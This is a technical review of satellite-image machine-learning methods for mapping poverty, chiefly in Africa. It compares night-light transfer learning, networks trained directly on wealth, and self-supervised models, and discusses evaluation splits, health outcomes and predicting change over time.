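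The comparison depends on using as much of the information in the lights as possible, as the Uganda figures suggest. Jean and colleagues tried using more than average brightness, which improved the predictions from the lights somewhat, but the image model still did better. It also did far better than simpler summaries of the daytime images, such as colour histograms.

### Could the accuracy be an accident?

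A model with 4,096 features might find patterns by chance, even with the ridge penalty and testing on held-out clusters. To check, Jean and colleagues randomly reassigned the images to survey locations, so a village might get the image of a place hundreds of kilometres away. They refitted the model to the mismatched data and recorded its r². They did this 1,000 times for each country and 1,000 times for the countries combined.

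In every case, the correct images gave a much higher r² than any of the 1,000 shuffled sets. Luck is not a serious explanation, because if the images contained no information about welfare, the correct set would be no more likely than any other to come first, and its chance of doing so in a given country would be about 1 in 1,000.

The shuffling test can't show what kind of information the images contain. A model that only distinguished towns from countryside would also pass. The 10 km squares of neighbouring clusters can also overlap, so a held-out village may share some of its images with a village used for fitting, and the two are likely to have similar living standards. Shuffling breaks this link too, so passing the test doesn't show that the model would work far from any surveyed village. Holding out whole regions or countries tests that better.

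An independent project on GitHub, *predicting poverty replication*, rebuilt the method from the published description, using newer software and later surveys. Its R² for consumption was 0.41 in Malawi, compared with 0.37 in the original, and 0.34 in Nigeria, compared with 0.42. The differences could come from the surveys, the images or the code. It also found that the method didn't work in Ethiopia, which wasn't among the original countries.

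### How a model can beat its own training label

Jean and colleagues compare brightness with features visible by day to explain how a model trained on night lights can predict welfare better than the lights themselves. Brightness hardly varies among the poorest places, but in the survey data roofing material and distance to urban areas changed steadily with consumption across the whole range. A network can learn to detect roofs because they help predict brightness in richer places, where brightness varies, and the regression can then use that feature to predict consumption in poorer places.

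Here is an invented example with six villages:

| Village | Consumption per person per day | Houses with metal roofs | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 10% | 0 |
| B | $2 | 20% | 0 |
| C | $3 | 30% | 0 |
| D | $4 | 40% | 5 |
| E | $5 | 50% | 10 |
| F | $6 | 60% | 15 |

Brightness can't separate A, B and C. But to predict that D, E and F have values of 5, 10 and 15, a network needs some feature of the daytime image that differs between them, such as the share of metal roofs. If one of its features tracks that share, the feature will also differ between A, B and C. The ridge regression can then learn from surveys that each extra 10 percentage points of metal roofing goes with another dollar a day.

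This is also why the researchers use the network's features and discard its brightness predictions. A perfect brightness prediction would be 0 for A, B and C, which is no more useful than the satellite reading.

However, the network could instead learn a feature that stays at zero until 30% of roofs are metal and rises only after that. This feature would predict brightness perfectly in the example but would not help rank the three poorest villages. The network can easily form such features because its layers set negative values to zero. The small gain of 0.04 in r² below the poverty line might mean that the network lost much of the relevant detail this way. It might also just reflect noisy surveys and the narrow range of consumption among the very poor.

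The roofing example is a hypothesis about what the network uses. Roofs vary with consumption in the survey data, but the filters the team illustrated responded to urban areas, nonurban areas, water and roads. Each pixel is 2.5 metres across, so a house five metres square covers about four pixels, and the network would have to tell metal from thatch by little more than colour and brightness. Tan and colleagues describe a study in Sri Lanka in which Engstrom and colleagues used sharper images to measure roof type, building density and the area of shadows, which indicates building height. A linear model using these and other visible features explained nearly 60% of the variation in village poverty rates and average consumption.

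Averaging can also make a model's predictions more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Suppose two villages look alike by day, but the satellite records one as too dark because of a temporary fault. A network trained on 150,000 images can't fit every such error, so it tends to predict the typical brightness of places that look like that, and errors unrelated to appearance largely cancel out. Errors that affect all similar villages remain, so if the sensor records every faintly lit village as 0, the network will learn that such places are dark.

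The network had already learned a good deal from ImageNet, so predicting better than the night lights doesn't by itself show that training on them helped. The two Ugandan models that used only image features allow a more direct test, because one of them was not trained on brightness. Xie and colleagues got an AUC of 0.690 without that training and 0.761 with it, in one country and with one kind of network.

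## Is the night-light step needed, and does a better night-light score help?

In the Uganda test, retraining an ImageNet network on night lights made it better at finding poor places. But neither the original nor the retrained network learned its features from welfare data, because the survey covered only 643 clusters of households. Yeh and colleagues had about 30 times as many clusters, enough to train a network directly on wealth, and they compared that network with the night-light method.

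### Training on wealth directly

Their 19,669 clusters come from 43 DHS surveys in 23 African countries between 2009 and 2016. The team matched each cluster with a free image from the US government's Landsat satellites. Landsat pixels are 30 metres wide, compared with 2.5 metres for the Google images in the 2016 study, but the images have seven bands, covering infrared and heat as well as visible colours. To remove clouds, the team took the median value of each pixel over three years. It also collected night-light images of the same areas, from DMSP for 2009–11 and from VIIRS for later years.

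The network was ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. It started from ImageNet weights, and training adjusted all its filters to reduce the error in predicted asset wealth. Researchers call this end-to-end training because the network learns to predict wealth directly from images, without an intermediate task such as predicting night-light brightness.

The team divided the 23 countries into five groups with about 3,900 villages each. It trained on three groups, used the fourth to choose settings, tested on the fifth, and rotated the groups until it had tested on every country. A prediction for a village in Malawi, for example, comes from a model trained without data from Malawi.

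Here is how well each model predicted wealth in these held-out countries:

| Model | What it uses to predict | Average r² within a country and year | r² for all villages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | One brightness value | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Nearest neighbours | One brightness value | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Night-light transfer | Daytime image | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Network trained on wealth | Night-light image | 0.69 | 0.66 |
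| Network trained on wealth | Daytime image | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Combined networks | Both images | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The nearest-neighbour model predicts a new place's wealth by averaging the wealth of the surveyed places closest to it in brightness. It does much better than a straight line because wealth doesn't rise evenly with brightness, and the model can follow a curve. Suppose places with a brightness of 0, 2, 10 and 60 have asset scores of −0.6, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1. Brightness then determines wealth exactly, but a straight line fitted to the four points has an r² of only 0.51.

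Given enough survey data, night lights and daytime images predict which places are wealthier about equally well, and using both adds very little. The table also suggests that night lights are more useful as an input than as a training label. Satellites already measure brightness everywhere a wealth estimate might be wanted, so a model can use that measurement directly instead of learning to predict it from a daytime image.

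*Poverty Prediction with Public Landsat 7 Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning* reports a similar result for five countries, again with one country held out at a time. Four networks trained to classify brightness predicted wealth with r² values of 0.63 to 0.65, no better than the 0.66 that the paper's flexible model got from brightness alone.

### A high light score and a lower wealth score

The transfer model in Yeh and colleagues' comparison was trained to predict night lights and did so very well, with an r² of 0.82 to 0.90 depending on the bands used. Its r² for wealth was 0.59, which is 0.10 lower than that of the network trained directly on wealth.

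Some of that gap may come from the image bands each model used rather than from night lights. The team says in one place that the transfer model used all the bands and in another that it used only ordinary colour. If the 0.59 comes from the colour version, the directly trained network had four extra bands to work with.

A score of 0.90 on lights would be compatible with almost any score on wealth. Let a be the correlation between a model's predictions and night lights, and b the correlation between night lights and wealth. The correlation between the predictions and wealth must then lie between

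ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Yeh and colleagues give an r² of about 0.3 between lights and asset wealth, so b² is 0.3. If someone used the predicted brightness itself as a wealth score, the possible results would be:

| r² for predicting lights | Lowest possible r² for wealth | Highest possible r² for wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

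As the light score improves, the lowest possible wealth score rises, but the highest possible one falls. A perfect map of asset wealth would predict lights with an r² of only 0.3. The transfer model isn't bound by these limits, because it discards the brightness prediction and fits the network's features to survey data. But the table shows why a high light score alone is weak evidence that a model predicts wealth well, and why maximising it would be a poor goal.

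Researchers first trained models on night lights because survey data was scarce, so the comparison matters most when there are few labels. Yeh and colleagues repeated the training with a random 5% of the clusters, fewer than 1,000, and averaged the results of three trials. Their best directly trained models still beat the transfer model.

That result is surprising and considerably weakens the case for the night-light step. But it doesn't show that a network using only daytime images would do better with so few labels, because some of the directly trained models also took night-light images as an input. The labels also had fairly little noise, since a DHS cluster in their data averages about 26 surveyed households, compared with about four for the groups in the Uganda test.

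The team then simulated a programme for the poorer half of villages, using each model to choose the villages. A village counts as correctly assigned if the survey data would have led to the same decision. The combined model assigned 81% of villages correctly, the transfer model 75% and the straight line on brightness 62%, compared with 50% for random selection. Each model selects exactly half the villages, so every village it wrongly includes takes the place of a poor one, and the models missed 19%, 25% and 38% of the poor villages. These figures treat the surveys as correct, so they probably understate the models' accuracy a little.

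Yeh and colleagues caution that their transfer results aren't directly comparable with those of 2016. They covered 23 countries instead of five, and they had to predict exact brightness values instead of three classes because DMSP and VIIRS use different units. Their coarser images may matter more, because one Landsat pixel covers 900 square metres, usually more than a house and its yard. A network can't learn much about individual roofs from such images, whatever it is trained to predict. The comparison also leaves out the obvious compromise of training on brightness first and then adjusting every layer on wealth. The team froze the transfer network after the brightness stage and fitted only its last layer to the surveys.

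### Two dark villages with different roofs

Training on brightness can lose information about wealth because the training error depends only on brightness. For daytime images xᵢ with brightness bᵢ, training reduces

Σᵢ (bᵢ − h(φ(xᵢ)))²

where φ(xᵢ) is the feature vector and h is the last layer, which turns the features into a brightness prediction. The lowest achievable error comes from predicting, for each image, the average brightness of places that look like it. If two kinds of village have the same average brightness, giving them identical features costs nothing.

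Take two villages without electric light:

| | Village P | Village Q |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with metal roofs | 10% | 80% |
| Brightness | 0 | 0 |
| Asset index | −1.0 | −0.2 |

Suppose one network has a feature that measures the share of metal roofs, and another produces the same features for P and Q. Both networks can predict a brightness of 0 for both villages with zero error, so training does not favor either one. Only the first network's features can be used to tell the villages apart later. A regression on survey data using the second network's features can do no better than predict −0.6 for both villages, for a total squared error of 0.32.

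If the network were trained directly on wealth, that error of 0.32 would appear during training, and changing the filters to respond to roofs would reduce it. Training on brightness doesn't correct the filters in this way for villages that are equally dark.

A real network may still learn about roofs from lit villages, or its ImageNet filters may already respond to roofs. For wealth, the transfer model's r² of 0.59 is well above the 0.41 from a straight line fitted to brightness, but nearest neighbours on brightness alone did better, with an r² of 0.66.

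There is some evidence that networks trained on lights inherit the lights' mistakes. The 2017 Landsat paper compared each network's errors on wealth with the errors of a model that used brightness alone. The squared correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.69 to 0.74, and 0.76 for the 2016 model. So the networks tended to overestimate and underestimate the same villages as the brightness model. Noisy surveys would also produce some of this overlap, because when a village's surveyed wealth is too high by chance, every model's prediction looks too low. Making the same comparison for a network trained directly on wealth would help separate the two explanations, but the paper did not include one.

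### Does predicting lights better help?

A study using census data on 218,000 villages in six Indian states allows a more direct comparison of training labels. In *On monitoring development indicators using high resolution satellite images*, Suraj, Gupta and colleagues (2017) trained one network to predict DMSP brightness and another of the same design to predict 16 census measures of housing and possessions. The first network predicted brightness well, with an R² of up to 0.79 on held-out places.

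The asset network was better at predicting assets, as one would expect. But the team also used the features of both networks to predict four outcomes that neither had trained on:

| Outcome in each village | R² with features from brightness training | R² with features from asset training |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy rate | 0.170 | 0.340 |
| Share of people in Scheduled Castes | 0.032 | 0.102 |
| Share of people in Scheduled Tribes | 0.323 | 0.531 |
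| Share of people working | 0.125 | 0.194 |
| All four, weighted by variance | 0.176 | 0.314 |

(Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes are India's official categories for historically disadvantaged groups.)

Suraj and colleagues suggest that noise in the census may explain why the brightness features predicted assets poorly. Noise could lower both networks' scores, but it can't easily explain the gap between them, since both were scored against the same census data. The gap more likely arose because training on 16 asset measures leads a network to detect more of what is in the image than training on a single brightness value does. The asset network's scores in the table may be somewhat inflated, because it had trained on asset data from most of the same villages and might have memorised some of it. A country with 218,000 labelled villages also doesn't have the shortage of labelled data that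 the night-light step was meant to address.

In *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sarmadi, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023) tested whether more night-light data would help predict wealth in Tanzania. They trained the same kind of network on three sets of images and used each set to predict the wealth of the same 608 DHS clusters. Each set included every available image with noticeable light and a sample of dark ones. The smallest set, from Tanzania alone, had about 1,800 lit images, and the largest, which added neighbouring countries, had about 182,000.

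Training on 100 times as many lit images raised the R² for wealth from 0.57 to 0.61. When the features of nine adjoining images around each cluster were averaged, the same increase in data raised it from 0.65 to 0.67. Averaging over a wider area, which needs no extra brightness training, therefore helped more than the additional night-light data. Sarmadi and colleagues point out that the filters illustrated in earlier papers might have looked much the same before any training on lights. If so, pictures of filters that respond to roads and towns are poor evidence that the night-light step taught the network to detect them.

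More training data is only an indirect measure of how well a network predicts lights. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the Philippines. Sako and Martinez (2021), in *Seeing poverty from space, how much can it be tuned?*, trained several networks to sort daytime images into three brightness classes, then used their features to predict local poverty rates. These are the results for two pairs of networks:

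| Daytime images | Share of images put in the wrong brightness class | R² for poverty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m per pixel | 5.9% | 0.42 |
| 10 m per pixel | 12.0% | 0.45 |
| 0.9 m per pixel | 22.1% | 0.72 |
| 0.9 m per pixel | 20.4% | 0.65 |

(The 0.65 is calculated from the size of the network's typical error on the same test areas.)

In each pair, the network that was better at predicting lights was worse at predicting poverty. I expect little of that pattern to hold in a larger test, because Sako and Martinez scored the poverty predictions on only 43 areas and the first pair used two different versions of the night-light data. Comparisons between the pairs are also unreliable, because the pairs differ in image sharpness, image coverage and brightness classes.

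No published study seems to score many networks on predicting both night-light brightness and wealth, then plot one score against the other. A team could do a version of this with few resources by saving copies of one network throughout its brightness training, fitting each copy's features to the same survey, and checking whether the wealth score keeps rising with the light score or levels off.

Without such a test, some researchers assume that the scores rise together. Ramzan, Khaddim and colleagues (2024), in *Gated-Attention Feature-Fusion Based Framework for Poverty Prediction*, call accurate night-light prediction crucial for predicting income in Punjab, Pakistan. They report an R² of 0.75 for income but no score for lights. They also describe giving low brightness values to low-income clusters and high values to high-income ones. If they built the training labels that way, the first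 stage was already trained on information about income, so the 0.75 can't show that real night lights helped.

### Learning from images without labels

When Xie and colleagues proposed the night-light step, they considered training on unlabelled images instead. They argued that a network trained this way might waste capacity on details unrelated to wealth, while brightness labels would guide it toward relevant ones. The argument was reasonable, but the labels can also guide a network away from relevant details, as the two dark villages show. Many newer models learn from unlabelled images through self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the images themselves.

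Jarry, Chaumont and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of CNN-based Methods for Poverty Estimation from Satellite Images*, describe one of the simpler methods. It cuts three tiles from a large satellite image: an anchor (a), a neighbour close to it (n) and a more distant tile (d). The network turns each tile into a feature vector, and training reduces

max(0, D(a, n) − D(a, d) + m)

where D is the distance between two feature vectors and m is a chosen margin. If D(a, n) is 2, D(a, d) is 2.5 and m is 1, the error is 0.5. Training then brings the neighbours' features closer together or pushes the distant tile's features away, until the gap between the distances is at least 1.

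The method doesn't use brightness, so two dark villages far apart can end up with very different features. Its own weakness is that it gives neighbouring places similar features, even if one is much poorer than the other.

Tempov, which a team including Lobell introduced in April 2026, uses a different task. It trains on three million pairs of images from about 250,000 settlements around the world. Each pair shows one place in two seasons of the same year. One copy of the network, the teacher, processes the image from one season. A second copy, the student, processes the other season's image, or small image crops, and training makes its output match the teacher's. Fields change colour between seasons but roads and buildings mostly don't, so the network learns features that reflect the lasting parts of a place. A second task hides patches of the student's image and trains the student to match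 the teacher's output for those patches. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

The team then adapts the network to asset data without retraining all of it. For selected weight matrices W₀, it keeps W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns has about a million entries. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction has only 16,384 numbers to learn, which reduces the risk of overfitting a small survey.

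In Malawi, Tempov needed only 10% of the samples from a 2016 survey, or 144 pairs of images and wealth scores, to do about as well as competing satellite models that used the whole survey. But the models had already trained on Malawi's full 2008 census. The result therefore shows that Tempov can update an old census with few new samples, but it is much weaker evidence about countries that have no census data to start from.

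The team didn't compare its method with a network trained on night lights, so the Malawi test can't show that self-supervised learning is better than the night-light step. It also isn't clear that the new method predicts wealth more accurately overall. A single Tempov model for Africa, tested on held-out places in countries it had trained on, had an r² of 0.68 and an R² of 0.63. Yeh and colleagues' combined model had an r² of 0.67 to 0.70 in countries it hadn't trained on, although for an older set of surveys. Tempov does work from daytime images alone, without night lights as a label or an input.

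### Ready-made features

Some developers now publish the features themselves, usually called embeddings, so users don't need to run a network on any images. AlphaEarth, available through Google's Earth Engine platform, describes each place with 64 numbers. Pettersson and Daoud (2025), in *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*, used these embeddings to predict a wealth index for about 16,600 DHS clusters in 25 African countries. The embeddings took up 45.6 megabytes, and they estimate that the equivalent satellite images would need 51.5 gigabytes. Every model they tried finished training within 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

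A small neural network using only the 64 numbers had an R² of 0.546. Pettersson and Daoud also tried graph neural networks, which combine each place's features with those of places linked to it. Linking surveyed clusters to one another made no difference. The published location of each cluster is deliberately shifted, and linking each cluster to the known settlements where it might really be raised the R² to 0.569. This gain is small and uncertain, since the score varied by about 0.05 between test groups. The test groups were split by survey rather than by country, so a model could train on one Nigerian survey and be tested on another.

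A model that uses ready-made embeddings can't recover information they leave out, and the same is true of the frozen network in the night-light method. To test how much this matters, the Tempov team compared a linear model fitted to frozen features with adapting the network, using data from Malawi. Adapting the network was better at every survey size. With frozen features, Tempov reached an average R² of 0.39, while Prithvi-v2, another general satellite model, stayed near or below zero even with the whole survey.

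## Do the predictions hold in other countries, for other outcomes and in later years?

A government with no survey of its own would have to use a model fitted in another country. A health ministry might want a map of child malnutrition instead of wealth, and an aid agency might want to know which villages have become poorer since the last survey. Models that use satellite images predict wealth fairly well across borders, but they predict most health outcomes badly. They also predict changes in wealth badly, except in one recent test with unusually good data.

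### From one country to another

Jean and colleagues fitted a model in each of their countries and applied it to the others. Each country's own model predicted best, but models from other countries often came close. Models fitted to all the surveys together did almost as well as the single-country models. This is weaker evidence than the cross-country tests about countries without surveys, because the training data included other villages in the test country. The sample was small, with at most five countries, all in sub-Saharan Africa.

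The 23-country study by Yeh and colleagues is a stronger test. The model's r² averaged 0.70 in held-out countries and was at least 0.50 in each. Averaging the villages in each district raised the figure to 0.83, because errors in individual villages partly cancel out. Accuracy was only weakly related to a country's poverty rate, urbanisation or inequality, so it would be hard to predict where the model will do badly. Accuracy was somewhat lower where households in the same village differed a lot in wealth. The model was also better at separating rich villages from poor ones than the poor from the nearly poor.

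*Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2021) used surveys from 56 countries in Africa and elsewhere. Its model combined satellite images with data on mobile networks and Facebook use. Tested on one held-out country at a time, the model did slightly worse than Yeh and colleagues' model, probably because the 56 countries differ more from one another than the 23 African ones do. Models fitted in a single country worked best in neighbouring countries.

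*High-Resolution Poverty Maps in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2020) reports a much higher result than the rest, an average R² of 0.856 for models that trained on 24 countries and predicted the 25th. Even with accurate village coordinates, Yeh and colleagues' score would rise only to about 0.77. The higher score might reflect better inputs or an easier set of places, and it needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

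### Right order, wrong level

Lobell and the rest of the Tempov team tested their model in African countries it hadn't trained on. The r² stayed above 0.65, compared with 0.68 for models trained on the country's own surveys. But the predictions were less reliable as absolute values, which lowers R² without lowering r².

The two scores are linked by

R² = r² − (k − r)² − b²

where r is the correlation between predicted and measured wealth, k is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the measurements, and b is the average error in standard deviations of measured wealth. The subtracted terms are penalties for the wrong spread and the wrong average.

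Suppose r² is 0.65 and the spread is ideal, so that k equals r. If the predictions are half a standard deviation too high on average, R² is 0.65 − 0.25, or 0.40. A government could still choose its 200 poorest villages just as well, but it couldn't safely compare those villages with ones across the border.

A small survey could correct much of this. In the example, the remaining errors have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.65), or about 0.59, so a team that surveyed a random sample of 100 villages could estimate the average error with a standard error of about 0.06. Training a model from scratch would take far more villages.

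### Why random splits flatter a model

Researchers who test a model within one country often assign villages to the training and test groups at random, so most test villages have a similar training village nearby. Chi and colleagues give the extreme case of a town that covers two map squares, one used for training and the other for testing. A flexible model could learn to recognise the town in the training square and predict the same wealth for the test square.

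A model could get a respectable-looking r² without learning anything general, by copying the wealth of the nearest training village. If the wealth of neighbouring villages has a correlation of 0.7, the model's r² will be 0.7², or 0.49. But this method wouldn't work in a region with no surveys, because there would be no nearby training villages to copy.

Chi and colleagues compared random splits with two stricter tests. In one, they held out whole countries. In the other, they picked a random place in a country, trained the model on the places nearest to it and tested it on the farthest ones. The model explained 56% of the variation in wealth with this split by distance and up to 70% with the other tests. They used the split by distance for most of their analysis, so their headline numbers look worse than those of less careful papers.

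Other teams also keep neighbouring places in the same group when they split their data. Yeh and colleagues, in their tests within countries, grouped villages whose images overlapped at all. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which the researchers deleted places between groups until the groups were more than 9.5 km apart. Even that may not be enough, because villages 10 km apart can share a market, a road and a climate. Stricter splits also lower scores by varying amounts. In a Sri Lankan study, *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026), the difference between random and grouped splits was 4.1 percentage points.

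Statisticians disagree about whether stricter tests are better. *Evaluation challenges for geospatial ML* (2023) quotes one group that calls spatial splits essential and another that says nobody should use them to judge a map's accuracy. Both can be right, because the best test depends on where people will use the map. If surveyors visited a random sample of villages across a country, an unsurveyed village is typically about as close to a surveyed one as a randomly held-out village is. A random split then estimates the map's accuracy roughly correctly, while a spatial split underestimates it. If people will use the map in a province that surveyors couldn't enter because of fighting, or in another country, a random split overestimates its accuracy.

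The government in the earlier example had a random sample of 300 villages, so a random split would be a fair test of how well a model predicts poverty in villages outside the sample, but not of how well the map works four years later.

### Outcomes other than wealth

In *Can Human Development be Measured with Satellite Imagery?* (2017), Head, Manguin and colleagues tested whether the night-light method could predict more than wealth. They used DHS surveys from Rwanda, Nigeria, Haiti and Nepal, with 289 to 896 clusters per country. For each country they trained one network on night lights, then used the same image features to fit a separate ridge regression for each of eleven indicators.

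The team first checked that they could reproduce the results for wealth. The R² was 0.74 in both Rwanda and Nigeria, compared with 0.75 and 0.68 in the 2016 study. It was 0.64 in Nepal and 0.51 in Haiti. These last two results are good evidence that the method works outside Africa, but not that a model trained in Africa would work elsewhere, because the team trained new models in each country.

No other indicator did as well as wealth. These are the results for five of the eleven in Rwanda:

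| Outcome | R² in Rwanda |
|---|---|
| Asset wealth | 0.74 |
| Households with electricity | 0.69 |
| Level of education | 0.47 |
| Time needed to reach drinking water | 0.26 |
| Children's weight for their height | 0.06 |

Electricity is one of the items in the wealth index, so its high score is not really a separate success. Predictions of education were reasonably good in all four countries, with an R² between 0.47 and 0.64. Predictions of children's height and weight and adults' haemoglobin (a blood test for anaemia) were poor in all four, and the R² for weight for height was never above 0.11. Women's body mass index was surprisingly predictable, with an R² of 0.31 to 0.47, perhaps because women in richer places tend to weigh more.

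For some indicators, the accuracy of the predictions varied widely between countries. The R² for the number of mosquito nets per household was 0.05 in Haiti and 0.63 in Nepal. Nepal has hot lowlands and high mountains, so a model might predict nets well there from the terrain alone. If so, it would not help anyone decide which lowland villages lack nets.

The R² for electricity, by contrast, was lowest in Nepal, at 0.24, compared with 0.44 in Nigeria, 0.54 in Haiti and 0.69 in Rwanda. Head and colleagues point out that Nepal was sparsely populated and had about twice the electrification rate of the other countries. Many places there may have had electricity without giving off much light, so training a network on night lights might teach it little about who had it. Wide access also leaves less variation between villages, which can lower R² even if the typical error stays the same.

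### Is the signal missing or the method wrong?

Head and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The images may not contain the information needed to predict these outcomes, since a village with many malnourished children can look the same from above as one with few. Or the information may be there, but a method designed to predict wealth may need changes to extract it.

The early models gave direct evidence that poor tuning can make a signal appear to be missing. They used the default penalty in the ridge regression rather than one chosen by cross-validation. This hardly mattered in Rwanda, where the R² for wealth was 0.71, but the R² was only 0.53 in Nigeria and 0.35 in Nepal. Tuning the penalty and training more thoroughly later raised these to 0.74 and 0.64.

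To find out which change mattered, the team trained models for Haiti with all eight combinations of three settings. Changing how fast the network learned shifted the R² by at most 0.04, and removing the penalty on the network's weights had no detectable effect. Using the default ridge penalty lowered the R² by at least 0.13 for wealth and by about 0.50 for children's weight for height, which would have put the R² for weight for height well below zero. Testing the default only on wealth in Rwanda would not have revealed this problem.

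Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the low scores for child health come from the tuned models. Noise in the surveys is a more likely cause for some outcomes. The wealth index combines many answers, so errors in individual answers partly cancel, while most other indicators each come from a single question.

Child mortality shows how severe this can be. Yeh, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *SustainBench*, published a set of standard tests that included health and education in countries held out from training. Their nearest-neighbour baseline had these scores:

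| Outcome | r² in held-out countries |
|---|---|
| Asset wealth | 0.63 |
| Women's body mass index | 0.42 |
| Water | 0.40 |
| Sanitation | 0.36 |
| Women's years of education | 0.26 |
| Child mortality | 0.01 |

The mortality data cover about 1.94 million children in 105,582 clusters, or about 18 per cluster. Suppose 6% of children die before the age of five. A typical cluster would record about one death, and chance alone would give its measured rate a standard deviation of √(0.06 × 0.94 / 18), or 5.6 percentage points. If the true rates differ between clusters with a standard deviation of 3 points, even a perfect map of them would have an r² of only 3² / (3² + 5.6²), or 0.22, with the measured rates. The model's r² of 0.01 is still very poor, but most of the variation it failed to predict was probably due to chance.

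Some later work has predicted health better, mostly by using more than images. Yeh and colleagues (2020) cite published maps of Africa with an r² of 0.49 for child stunting (being too short for one's age) and 0.47 for diarrhoea. Those maps combine geographic data with survey results from surrounding places, so they deliberately use the similarity between neighbouring places. They suggest that child growth varies predictably from place to place, even though the night-light features did not capture this pattern.

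*Application and Validation of Geospatial Foundation Model Data* (2025) tested 15 outputs of health programmes in Malawi. The researchers combined ready-made satellite features with Google's population data and mobile phone records. In cross-validation, the R² was 0.57 for new HIV cases and 0.47 for child vaccinations. Models that used such features predicted 13 of the 15 outputs better than ordinary interpolation between places. But these outputs measure what clinics did, and clinics in crowded areas usually see more patients. The same model predicted population density with an R² of 0.63, so some of its success may come from predicting where people live rather than how healthy they are.

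For now, a ministry can't assume that a good wealth map will also show the places with the worst child health. It would need to test predictions of each outcome separately, using surveys that cover enough children per village to measure it.

### Predicting change

Jean and colleagues couldn't test whether their method predicted change over time, because few dated series of sharp daytime images existed when they published it. Yeh and colleagues tested for change using Landsat images going back years. They matched DHS clusters with the nearest cluster in an earlier survey, and also used LSMS surveys that had returned to the same households in five countries. In both cases they subtracted the earlier asset index from the later one and trained models to predict the difference.

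The models explained 15% to 17% of the variation in these changes in held-out villages. Nearly all of that predictive power came from the daytime images. A network that used only daytime images had an r² of 0.15, while one that used only night lights had less than 0.01, although the two had predicted which places were richer equally well. Night-time brightness had barely changed in most of the villages.

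The team got a higher score by changing what the model predicted. They recorded how each household's possessions had changed and applied principal component analysis to those changes, instead of subtracting one index from another. This gives the most weight to possessions that changed a lot. If many families bought phones and few replaced their floors, phones would count for more than in the ordinary index. Daytime images explained 35% of the variation in this index of changes, and about 50% after the team averaged villages by district.

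The 50% figure applies to whole districts and to an index designed to capture as much change as possible. For judging whether a particular village has become wealthier by the usual measure, the relevant figure is 15% to 17%.

Even that may be optimistic. *Limitations of Non-Traditional Data* (Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos, 2024) used 6,401 observations of 2,128 clusters in five African countries, mostly from the same surveys but over a longer period. Its models used satellite images, night lights, rainfall, vegetation and OpenStreetMap data. They explained up to 52% of the differences in asset wealth between clusters, but less than 4% of the variation within clusters over time. For consumption, they explained less than 1% of the variation within clusters over time.

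Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos also trained a network much as Yeh and colleagues had, and it explained under 1% of the asset changes. They predicted each year's deviation from a cluster's average instead of the difference between two surveys, so this wasn't an exact replication. Neither restricting the data to years with better satellites nor dropping clusters with few households helped much. Requiring at least three years between visits raised the share of asset changes explained to 7%.

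### Why accuracy on levels doesn't carry over

A score for wealth levels depends almost entirely on the differences between places. In the data that Schmidt-Ott and Kis-Katos used, the asset index has an overall standard deviation of 1.00, but within a cluster over time it is only 0.22. Change therefore makes up 0.22², or about 5%, of the total variance. The overall score is roughly a weighted average:

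R² overall ≈ 0.95 × R² between places + 0.05 × R² over time

Their most accurate model scored 0.521 for differences between places and 0.022 for changes over time. From these scores, the formula gives an overall score of 0.496, close to the 0.494 they reported. A model that predicted every village's average wealth perfectly but always predicted no change would score 0.95 overall, so a high overall score doesn't show that a model can predict change.

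Many of the image features that help predict a village's wealth stay the same when that wealth changes. A model might learn that villages near a city or on flat farmland tend to be richer. If it predicts the same village's wealth in two different years, the city and the farmland contribute the same amount to both predictions, so they cancel out of the difference between them. Only features that change, such as new buildings or roads, can predict a change in wealth.

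Survey noise is also a much bigger problem for predictions of change than for predictions of levels. If true wealth has a variance of 1 and each survey adds an error with a variance of 0.1, a perfect prediction of levels would have an r² of 1/1.1, or 0.91. If the true wealth of villages in the two years has a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the true changes is 2 × (1 − 0.95), or 0.1. The errors of both surveys enter the difference and together add 0.2, so a perfect prediction of change would have an r² of only 0.1/0.3, or 0.33.

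The real data are probably in this range or worse. In Yeh and colleagues' sample, the average change was 0.08 standard deviations of the index, and the LSMS clusters had only about six households each. The team ran a simulation and concluded that it would be hard to build a model that did much better than theirs on such data.

### Change over a decade in Malawi and Mozambique

Censuses avoid much of this noise because they cover every household, and a decade gives villages more time to change. The Tempov team had two full censuses each for Malawi (2008 and 2018) and Mozambique (2007 and 2017), and tested their model on places held out from training:

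| Predicted quantity | R² in Malawi | R² in Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth at the earlier census | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Wealth at the later census | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Change, after training on both full censuses | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Change, after training on the later census and 5% of the earlier one | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The 0.69 and 0.46 are by far the best published results for change in village wealth. Clean data alone can't explain them, because the competing models used the same censuses and often did little better than chance at predicting change. Tempov's training on pairs of images from different seasons probably helped.

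However, a country with two full censuses already has data on how its villages changed. The last row of the table is closer to a case where someone would need the model, and there the score for change falls by more than half in Malawi and by more than a third in Mozambique. Censuses also cover every neighbourhood, so a held-out area probably has training areas right beside it. If neighbouring areas prosper or decline together, the scores may be too high, for the same reason that random splits inflate the scores for a map of levels.

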